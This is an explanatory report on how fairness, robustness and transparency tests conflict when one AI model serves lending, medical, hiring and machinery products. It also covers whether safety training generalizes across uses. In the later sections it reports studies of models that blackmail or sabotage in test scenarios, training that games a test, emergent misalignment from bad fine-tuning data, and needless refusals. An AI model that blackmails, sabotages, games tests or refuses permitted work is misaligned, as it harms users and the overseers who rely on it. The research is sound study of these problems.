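| Insulin app | Mostly exempt | From 2 August 2028 |
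| Press | Not covered | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

### Overlapping EU rules

The AI Act already had some ways to reduce duplicate work. A medical device maker can include the Act's tests and documents in the file it prepares under device law. A bank can meet most of the Act's quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. These provisions reduce paperwork, but the maker still has to satisfy both sets of requirements where they differ.

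The July amendment moved machinery out of the main regime. It also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's duties for other products, such as medical devices and toys, where the laws for those products already impose equivalent ones. Those limits apply only once the Commission acts, so until then a device maker should plan for both laws.

The Commission will find it difficult to decide what counts as equivalent. EU device law already requires the maker of the insulin app to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor the app after sale, so the Commission could reasonably remove a second duty to manage the same risks. Equivalence is harder to judge for accuracy, because a clinical evaluation might show that the app works well for patients on average even if it often mishears patients with one accent. If the Commission treated that evaluation as equivalent to the AI Act's duties on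 accuracy and information, the maker might no longer have to report the app's performance for that group.

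## Where the sector measures conflict

Regulators in all four sectors care about robustness, transparency and fairness, but they measure different things under those names. The table uses US rules for every sector except machinery, where EU rules are more detailed.

| Sector | Robustness | Transparency | Fairness | Who has to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Predicted against actual defaults; no set threshold | Main reasons for a refusal; usually four at most | Same answer whatever the applicant's race or sex, plus approval rates by group for mortgages and in some states; no set threshold | Lender |
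| Medical devices | Errors on clinical tasks; maker sets the pass mark | Whether users understand the output; maker sets the pass mark | Accuracy for each group of patients; maker sets the pass mark | Product maker |
| Hiring | Link between scores and job performance; significant at the 5% level | Published selection rates in New York City; no minimum | Impact ratio; 0.8 as a rule of thumb | Employer, with an auditor in New York City |
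| Machinery | Dangerous failures per hour; below 10⁻⁶ for level d and 10⁻⁷ for level e | Warnings and signals before a movement; no set threshold | Equal protection for workers of different sizes and builds; no set threshold | Machine builder, sometimes with a notified body |

The medical row follows the FDA's August proposals, which are not binding. Only four of the twelve cells on robustness, transparency and fairness contain a number, and each number measures something different. Most of these tests can coexist. For example, counting a press's dangerous failures doesn't stop a lender from giving reasons for a refusal. The hardest conflicts are in the fairness column, where some measures contradict each other even when one company applies them to the same applicants.

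### Equal error rates and a failed four-fifths test

Suppose a model sorts job or loan applicants from two groups of 1,000 each. Group A has 500 qualified members and group B has 300. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and approved | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and approved | 100 | 140 |
| All approved | 500 | 380 |
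| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 63% |

The impact ratio is 380 ÷ 500, or 0.76, so the model fails the four-fifths rule from the 1978 hiring guidelines. It passes a test of equal error rates but fails a test of equal predictive value, because 80% of approvals are correct in group A and only about 63% in group B.

Each measure supports a different argument. A lawyer for group B can point to the 120 missing approvals. The model's maker can answer that a qualified person has the same chance of approval in either group. A recruiter who learns that more than a third of group B's approvals are mistakes may distrust them all, which would hurt the 240 approved people who are qualified.

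The size of the approval gap depends on the *base rate*, the share of each group that is qualified. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) derive a formula for the gap when error rates are equal:

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The gap in approval rates here is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, the difference between 50% and 38%. A more accurate model widens the gap. A model that made no mistakes would approve 500 people in one group and 300 in the other, an impact ratio of 0.60. A coin toss would pass both the four-fifths rule and the test of equal error rates, because it would approve half of the qualified people and half of the unqualified people in each group.

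### The identity behind the conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) gives the equation that links the other quantities. With p for the base rate, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting approvals. In a group of N people, the model wrongly approves FPR × (1 − p) × N and correctly approves (1 − FNR) × p × N. The ratio of wrong to correct approvals is (1 − PPV)/PPV by definition. If p differs between two groups, PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be the same in both, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves an unqualified person.

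Fixing a failure on one measure can worsen a failure on another. Suppose the maker wants a predictive value of 80% in both groups and keeps the false negative rate at 20%. By the equation, the false positive rate in group B then has to be 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 8.6%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal predictive value is compatible with equal true positive rates if people accept such a difference in false positives. The model now approves 60 unqualified members of group B instead of 140, which lowers its impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60.

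A dispute about software used in US courts made the problem famous. The software, COMPAS, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who didn't. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Because these rates differed, some difference between the groups' error rates was unavoidable if the label was equally reliable for both.

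Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that output a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, people who turn out positive should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a panel of experienced loan officers would face the same limit.

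Perfect prediction removes the conflict between error rates and predictive value, but selection rates still differ, as the ratio of 0.60 shows. When base rates differ, only a model that predicts no better than chance can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates.

### Accepting small differences

These theorems concern exact equality, which regulators seldom require. The four-fifths rule allows one group's approval rate to be up to 20% lower than the other's. The model in the example would reach a ratio of 0.80 with only 20 more approvals in group B. If 6 of those people were qualified and 14 were not, group B's error rates would be 18% for qualified people and 22% for unqualified people, compared with 20% for both in group A, which few people would call a serious imbalance.

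Bell, Bynum and colleagues develop this reply in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They allowed the two error rates and predictive value each to differ by up to five percentage points between groups, and found many workable combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. In real data on 16 prediction tasks, they often found selections of people that met all three limits without reducing predictive value. For one Ukrainian school exam, however, they found none that met the limits between girls and boys, although the base rates were close, at 4% for girls and 11% for boys.

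Their search used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the information on an application form. A large relative difference can also fall within a limit set in percentage points. Suppose a stricter model approves 60% of the qualified in both groups, 7% of the unqualified in group A and 3% of the unqualified in group B. Its predictive value is about 90% in both groups, so it meets all three limits. Yet an unqualified person in group A is more than twice as likely to be approved as one in group B, and the impact ratio is 0.60.

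*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that companies should keep several conflicting measures and set a tolerance for each, because each measure reflects an idea of fairness that some people hold, and a model trained towards a single score tends to exploit that score's weaknesses. This is good advice for deciding what to publish, but it doesn't settle whether a judge should find 0.76 lawful or whether an employer should interview the next 20 people in group B.

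Adding more measures doesn't remove the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria while the groups still differ in some way that the list doesn't cover. A vendor's passing results therefore show only that its tool met the criteria tested.

### Better data

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) recommends collecting more data where unfairness comes from small samples or missing information. For example, a CV tool may misjudge graduates of foreign universities because it was trained on few of their CVs. More examples can reduce those errors without making the tool less accurate for anyone else.

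Suppose better data allows the model in the example to approve 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified people in both groups. Predictive value rises to 90% in group A and 79% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 11. But the model now approves 500 people in group A and 340 in group B, so the impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.68. An employer that made this improvement would reject fewer qualified people from each group but look worse under the four-fifths rule.

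Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain the first half of that result. They add up two kinds of unfairness: scores that mean different things in different groups, and unequal scores for people with the same outcome. If a model's scores are accurate for the whole population, the weighted total equals a fixed "unfairness budget":

budget = mean squared error × difference in group make-up between the qualified and the unqualified

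In the example, group A makes up 62.5% of the qualified and 41.7% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.208. If approval and refusal each count as a score, the better data cuts the budget's total unfairness from 0.032 to 0.018. An adjustment increases the total if it reduces accuracy, and can only move unfairness from one kind to the other if accuracy stays the same. The impact ratio isn't part of the budget, so it can get worse as the total falls. Unfairness in one direction can also cancel unfairness in the other and make the total look small, so a company should report the parts as well.

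#### When the labels are wrong

These measurements assume that we know who is qualified. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a better fairness score proves little if the labels came from discriminatory decisions. Suppose past recruiters wrongly marked 100 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the model, trained on their decisions, approved only 20 of them. Counting those 100, the model approved 260 of group B's 400 qualified members. It rejected 35% of them, compared with 20% in group A, even though the audit reported equal error rates.

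The impact ratio would still be 0.76, because it doesn't depend on the labels. This is a strong reason to keep measuring selection rates even where no law requires it. A low ratio can't show whether the groups really differ or the labels are wrong, but it gives the employer a reason to recheck a sample of rejected CVs by hand.

#### Removing group information or changing incentives

Smola and Smola show that removing all information about group membership from the data the model uses does not solve the problem either. If base rates differ, data that looks the same for the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, no longer helps to predict who is qualified. A developer can remove some of the group information, with a corresponding loss of accuracy.

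*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the model, for example by repaying more reliably when repayment earns a better rate. A model can then have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups, but only if members of different groups receive different rewards or penalties for the same result. A lender would have to offer two equally rated borrowers different terms because of their group, which credit law forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex.

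### Contradictory measures, contradictory rules and different tests

The conflict between the impact ratio, error rates and predictive value is mathematical, so a regulator can't remove it by rewriting a rule. Someone has to decide which measure matters most for each use. Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice.

In other conflicts, one rule forbids what another encourages. The employer in the example could reach 0.80 by accepting slightly lower scores from group B, and its error rates would barely change. If the groups are defined by race or sex, federal employment law prohibits that adjustment. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) reports that guidelines from 1979 had let employers take some race- or sex-conscious steps after an analysis found an adverse impact, but employers can no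 longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

According to Husch Blackwell's summary, the former EEOC officials point to how the Supreme Court majority addressed this tension in the New Haven firefighters case. The majority allowed an employer to make a race-conscious correction if it had a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. That standard reconciles the rules, but an employer with a ratio of 0.76 and no validation study would struggle to know whether it meets the standard.

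A safer option is for the employer to lower the cut-off for everyone. Suppose the model then approves 90% of the qualified and 35% of the unqualified in both groups. It approves 625 people in group A and 515 in group B, a ratio of 0.82. But the number of unqualified people it approves rises from 240 to 420. That may be acceptable if approval leads to a short interview, but not if it leads to a loan. The employer could also compare the results of several versions of the tool for each group, then use one version for everyone. Even then, a rejected applicant might argue that the employer chose that version because of race.

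#### Collecting race and sex in order to test

A company can't calculate any of these group measures without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. The federal change left state disparate-impact laws in place, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In states with such laws, a lender that offers car loans, credit cards or personal loans can be liable for a gap that federal rules normally stop it from measuring directly.

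In hiring, the EEOC proposed on 23 July to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports (EEOC, 2026). Seyfarth, a law firm, calls them the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic data on the workforce. An employer that wants to test the CV tool needs its own applicant records, so losing the reports would matter more to outsiders such as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*.

#### Sorting the conflicts

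Many apparent conflicts are only differences between tests. A vendor can both swap names on CVs and calculate the impact ratio, even if the two results disagree.

| What seems to conflict | Type of conflict | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, equal error rates and equal predictive value | Measures that cannot all hold when base rates differ | Put one first and report the others |
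| Closing a gap without using race or sex | Rules that pull in opposite directions | Change the tool or the cut-off for everyone |
| Measuring a gap without asking about race or sex | Rules that pull in opposite directions | Estimate group membership and report the uncertainty |
| Name swaps, impact ratio and accuracy by group | Different tests | Run all of them |
| Clinical errors, default forecasts and dangerous failures per hour | Different tests | Run the one that suits each product |
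| Strict scope limits and few needless refusals | Measures that cannot both be perfect with an imperfect filter | Set a limit for each error |
| A frozen approved version and an urgent fix | Rules that pull in opposite directions | Agree on the procedure in advance |
| Reasons for applicants and documents for engineers | Different tests | Produce both and check that they agree |

### One model flagged for every group and for none

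Two tests meant to measure the same thing can give conflicting results. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) kept one model fixed and changed only the test. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write about Christian men, Muslim men, Christian women and Muslim women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers.

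The researchers used four families of prompts, which asked for a job applicant's profile, a story, an account of a workplace incident and a personnel memo. Each family had five wordings. They ran every prompt five times at each of two randomness settings, producing 3,200 texts. A simple program then searched the texts for any of twelve words on a list of stereotypes. The table shows the share of texts that contained at least one.

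| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Personnel memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

An auditor who used 5% as the threshold for flagging a group would flag every group when testing stories, none when testing personnel memos, only Christian men when testing applicant profiles, and only Muslim men and women when testing workplace incidents. Four auditors who each tested one of these kinds of text could all publish accurate reports and still give readers four different impressions of the same model.

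The keyword count is a crude measure. The list includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", and a story can easily mention a quiet office or an emotional farewell. Stories were also about 30% longer than the other texts. Some of the high rate for stories probably reflects how people write fiction. A high rate for every group isn't alone evidence that the model treats the groups differently. The gap between the highest and lowest groups, 9.5 points for stories and 3.5 for memos, is more informative.

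The samples were also fairly small. Each cell in the table is based on 200 texts, so the 4% for Muslim men in personnel memos represents eight texts, and three more would have triggered the alarm. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of prompts with different random seeds, the rate for the worst-scoring group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The experiment involved one model and no hiring decisions, so it can't show how much a larger model's results would vary or whether any applicant would lose an interview.

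The main finding holds despite these limits, because a CV vendor needs results for its own prompt and the table shows that results from another prompt may not carry over. The same researchers found further evidence when they told a Mistral model that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe disliked travelling, then asked which was the manager. At the lower randomness setting, the model chose Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. At the higher setting, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. The remaining answers were ambiguous.

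The choice of test questions can also reverse the direction of a bias. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about people. When the questions combined race with social class and contained enough information to answer, the models were more accurate if the correct answer fitted a stereotype. When the questions combined race with gender, five of the six were more accurate if the correct answer contradicted one. A developer that published only one of these results would mislead its customers.

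Vladimirova and colleagues propose recording the prompts, settings and scoring behind each claim in a standard format called a Fairness Card. This lets others try different prompts, though a company can still choose the prompts that make its model look best.

### Strict limits and needless refusals

A model can look fair by declining to answer. When Boufaied and colleagues left out the information needed to identify the right person, the models mostly answered "unknown". That was correct, but it left too few other answers to compare the groups. Similarly, a CV tool that marked every applicant "unclear" would treat all groups equally but wouldn't help an employer choose between applicants.

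Refusals create a conflict in robustness too. Suppose the insulin app receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 ask for something outside its approved use, such as a dose for a child. A strict filter blocks 49 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 proper requests. A looser filter blocks 40 of the 50 and only 10 proper requests. The strict filter lets through one dangerous message instead of ten, but it denies help to 85 more patients. With either filter, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. A more accurate filter could reduce both, so this conflict is easier to reduce than the one between fairness measures.

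The right balance differs between products because needless refusals would count against the insulin app, while needless stops don't count against a press. If a developer trains its model to be as cautious as the machine builder would like, the app may fail. The product makers can set different filters, but a filter placed after the model can't recover an answer the model refused to give.

An average refusal rate can also hide unequal treatment. Vladimirova and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' safety filters refused requests about some genders, nationalities and religions more often than others. They object that many audits discard refusals as missing data. If the strict filter's 95 mistakes fell mainly on patients who write in non-standard English, an audit of only the answered requests would miss the problem. The app's maker should count refusals by group and treat each needless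 refusal as an error.

### A frozen version and an urgent fix

Validation applies only to the tested version of a model, so regulators and auditors have good reason to want that version frozen. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in that version has equally good reason to replace it the same day.

Suppose the insulin app handles 100,000 conversations a month, and its model has a fault that causes harm in 1 conversation in 10,000. Retesting a corrected version takes a month, during which the old one harms about 10 people. The developer could release the correction immediately, but it might introduce a new fault that causes harm in 1 conversation in 1,000, or about 100 people a month. Waiting is expected to do less harm only if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. The developer could roughly estimate that chance from how often earlier updates failed its tests.

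Some companies can avoid the choice. A lender can switch off its tool for a month and have loan officers read every file. The press builder can leave a faulty model in place if the speed limit and light curtain make its mistakes harmless. A patient who needs a dose tonight can't wait a month, so the app's maker should have an older, tested version ready, or a way to send patients back to their clinician's written plan.

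An advance agreement with the regulator also helps, and UpDoc already has one for some planned changes. A similar agreement for urgent fixes could define what counts as urgent, which short tests must come first and how soon the full tests must follow. The rules would still favour stability, but the maker could fix a known danger quickly without breaking the law.

### Reasons for an applicant and documents for an engineer

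Transparency rules conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly serve different readers who need different information. A refused borrower needs a few accurate reasons that she can act on or dispute, such as "Your debts are too high for your income." An engineer who maintains the loan tool needs to know which model version it uses, how it performs on blurred payslips and what changed in the last update.

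A single document that suits both the borrower and the engineer is hard to write. The main reason for a refusal is hard for the borrower to find in forty pages of test results, but nobody can trace a fault if the engineer gets only the refusal notice. Confidentiality adds to the difficulty, because a developer may agree to share a list of known weaknesses with a lender under contract but not with every applicant.

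The two documents still have to agree. If the engineer's tests show that address history causes most refusals, notices that give low income as the reason are probably wrong. The lender should compare a sample of its notices with the test results every time the model changes.

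## Whether training for one test changes behaviour in other uses

The lender, the app maker, the CV vendor and the machine builder all buy the same model. If the developer retrains it to do better on a hiring test, the other three products also change, for better or worse. In experiments, fixes for bias and misbehaviour often stop working when the prompt or task changes. Bad behaviour can spread more easily, since training a model on wrong advice in one field can worsen its answers in others. Training on accurate material from one sector usually has smaller side effects, but they vary a lot between models.

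### Instructions that failed in realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether instructions against bias still work in realistic hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks gave models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, such as a reminder of discrimination law. The instructions worked in short prompts, where the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

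The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CVs. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, though generally by a smaller margin.

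The gap vanished when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The written reasoning didn't help reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

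A tool that picks 50% of one group and 41% of the other narrowly passes the four-fifths rule, while one that picks 20% and 11% clearly fails it, although the gap is 9 points in both cases. Whether or not a tool passes, a decision that changes with the applicant's race may be unlawful disparate treatment.

Editing the model's internal calculations worked better. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for short scenarios about Black and white people and used the difference as a "direction" that tracks a person's apparent race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model read a CV, they reset its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 4 and 2, the value for every CV would be set to 3.

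The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a CV gave no name but listed a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit might also work in the loan tool, because the scenarios used to find the directions included credit decisions, but the realistic tests were all about hiring.

The edit requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the researchers could test it only on open models. A CV vendor that rents a model over the internet would need the developer to make the edit. The edit also wouldn't stop a tool from marking applicants down for career gaps, because the model can do that without recognising anyone's sex.

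### Training on the test

A developer can also train a model on examples that resemble a test, but the better score may not carry over to anything else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how this happened at Anthropic. Their test put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training:

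| Extra training data | Tokens (roughly, pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasons in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

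Training on situations like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice data did best in an audit, although the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in that data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act.

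Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for chat products but not for agents that use software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model didn't need the tools to answer. A developer that has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests in chat therefore can't assume it will refuse them when it controls a press.

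The equivalent mistake in hiring would be to train the model on thousands of CVs with swapped names. Its score on the name-swap test would probably improve, but the test would no longer be useful, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the model's loan decisions had become fairer.

Teaching a model reasons or character doesn't always change its behaviour in other uses either. Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so neither result refutes the other.

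### Wrong advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that drew attention to unwanted transfer. An earlier team trained GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

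*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the experiment to the kind of advice products give. The researchers generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it misbehave well beyond that field. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are also harder for product makers to find in training data.

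The effect is usually weaker when bad advice makes up only part of the data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers made six models by training two small ones separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, each mixed half and half with ordinary chats. Five of the six showed almost no wider misbehaviour. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, which misbehaved in 18% of its answers to unrelated questions. A medical data set with a few wrong answers is therefore probably much less dangerous than one that is wrong throughout, but the exception is a reason to test models trained on such data.

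Whether misbehaviour spreads to other uses seems to depend more on the type of task than on the topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). It trained models on bad answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve combinations. Misbehaviour spread easily across topics when the task stayed the same, but less easily across tasks. On this evidence, bad training data for a health adviser poses more risk to a financial adviser built on the same model than to a tool that summarises CVs.

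Askin and colleagues also found that training on good answers from almost any of the combinations reversed most of the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both the damage and the repair depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The apparently rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

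#### How far the effect holds in newer models

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen harmful data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including discrimination and deception. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

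For example, if discriminatory answers rise from 10% to 37%, the shift is 0.27 ÷ 0.90, or 0.30. The table shows average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Discrimination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.698 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.005 |

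The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least overall, which suggests that the problem may be shrinking. But Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive, and the result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact of the training method. In that model, the method adjusted the attention components, which relate the words of a text to one another, in only 16 of 64 layers, so the bad data may have affected it less than the others. The benchmark also does not show how the leading commercial models would respond.

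For twelve of the thirteen data sets, the researchers also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies misbehaved little more than before. The damage therefore came from the bad answers rather than from specialising in a field.

A product maker that runs only a short test can miss this kind of damage. The models trained on insecure code showed no misbehaviour on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, yet their average shift on discrimination was 0.18.

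### Accurate training for a sector

Few experiments train a model on good data for one sector and then measure its behaviour elsewhere, and most of those use small or old models. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of OLMo-2-7B on about 500 randomly chosen medical exam questions. Its accuracy on a separate medical exam rose by 3.3 percentage points, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 6.9. Its accuracy on a test of social bias fell by 2.6 points, but the result varied too much across three runs to show whether bias changed.

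Transfer can also be helpful. In the same study, training on empathetic conversations raised the model's score on school maths problems by 6.4 points.

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) made a larger comparison, with 216 runs on three very small models trained for health, law or finance. Health training lowered Gemma-2 2B's TruthfulQA score by 6.9 points and raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 1.5% to 11.8%. Legal training barely changed its refusals. Llama 3.2 1B became about 2 points more truthful after legal or finance training. Two models trained on the same data can change in opposite directions.

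The bias test in that study had only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The scores of the two models with safety training changed by no more than 3 points, so the test provides almost no evidence of whether they became more biased. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 10% of harmful requests. The figure was 70% in the study's first version because of a scoring mistake. The software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it recognised only straight apostrophes and the model often wrote curly ones.

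Nakao and Takemoto (2026) come closer to a test across two sectors in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 14 medically trained models and their general-purpose counterparts in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The medical model was safer in seven of the 14 pairs, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

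*JMedEthicBench* (2026) found clearer harm from medical training in conversations about medical ethics. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B. The open models in the robot study may have had less room to get worse, since the typical one already broke the rules in 73% of cases.

None of these experiments trained a model to be fair in one sector and then measured its fairness in another. The developer would most need such a result before trying to optimise one model for both the lender and the CV vendor.

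### Retraining, instructions or surrounding software

When the developer retrains the shared model, the side effects carry over to all four products. When the CV vendor fine-tunes its own copy, the loan tool doesn't change, but the CV tool may still change in ways the vendor didn't intend.

| Way to adapt the model | Products affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the shared model | All | A gain in one use can be a loss in another |
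| Product maker fine-tunes its own copy | Its own | Can weaken refusals or accuracy outside the task |
| Product maker adds instructions | Its own | Can fail when other text in the prompt changes |
| Someone edits the activations | Any that use the edit | Needs access to the weights |
| Product maker adds fixed limits outside the model | Its own | Works only for dangers that engineers can define |

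Product makers can try to limit the side effects of fine-tuning by choosing training examples carefully. Jung and colleagues' selection method cut the loss of truthfulness from 6.9 points to 3.8, but also cut the gain on the medical exam from 3.3 points to 1.5. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that training a model directly on written safety policies made it safer in medicine, law and finance while largely preserving its abilities in those fields.

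Adding general safety data can make a model less safe. When Paramkusham mixed such data into the health training, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse rose by a further 45 percentage points. Most of the added examples were helpful answers, so they probably taught the model to comply more often than to refuse.

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the direction in the original model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then strengthens it in the fine-tuned model's weights. On a medical version of Llama 2, a simple form of this repair cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, but a different attack became slightly more successful. Llama 2 is now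 very old, so a product maker would have to check the method on its own model.

Instructions are easy to add and remove, but they are a weak defence against serious harm. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The same reminders raised the share of harmless requests that MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused from 7% to 96%, which made it useless as a hospital assistant. A product maker should therefore test an instruction in the full prompt, with the customer's real details, and count needless refusals as well as failures.

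Software outside the model avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change the weights. A speed limit on the press and the insulin app's fixed dose calculation work the same way however the developer later trains the model. Software that adds text to the prompt is less predictable, as the earlier experiments with retrieved documents showed.

It makes sense to start with fixed limits where engineers can define the danger, use instructions for matters such as scope and tone, and fine-tune only if the product still isn't accurate enough. The maker has to repeat fine-tuning when the developer retires the old model, and the same examples may affect the new model differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught two models from different descriptions of how they should behave. They then gave both the same alignment training, which is meant to make a model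 behave as its developer intends, and the models ended up with different values.

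## Who should test what

After any change to a shared model, somebody has to check every product built on it. Developers publish their own test results with each major model, in documents called system cards. A card can exceed 200 pages, but few of its tests match a lending, medical, hiring or machinery rule. Researchers and companies have several ideas about who should run the missing tests, and each idea works better for some tests than for others.

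### What OpenAI and Anthropic test now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has chapters on harmful requests, robustness, health, factual errors and alignment. None has a section on demographic bias, credit or hiring. Vladimirova and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had at least mentioned a bias test called BBQ. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions about people from different groups to check whether a model relies on stereotypes.

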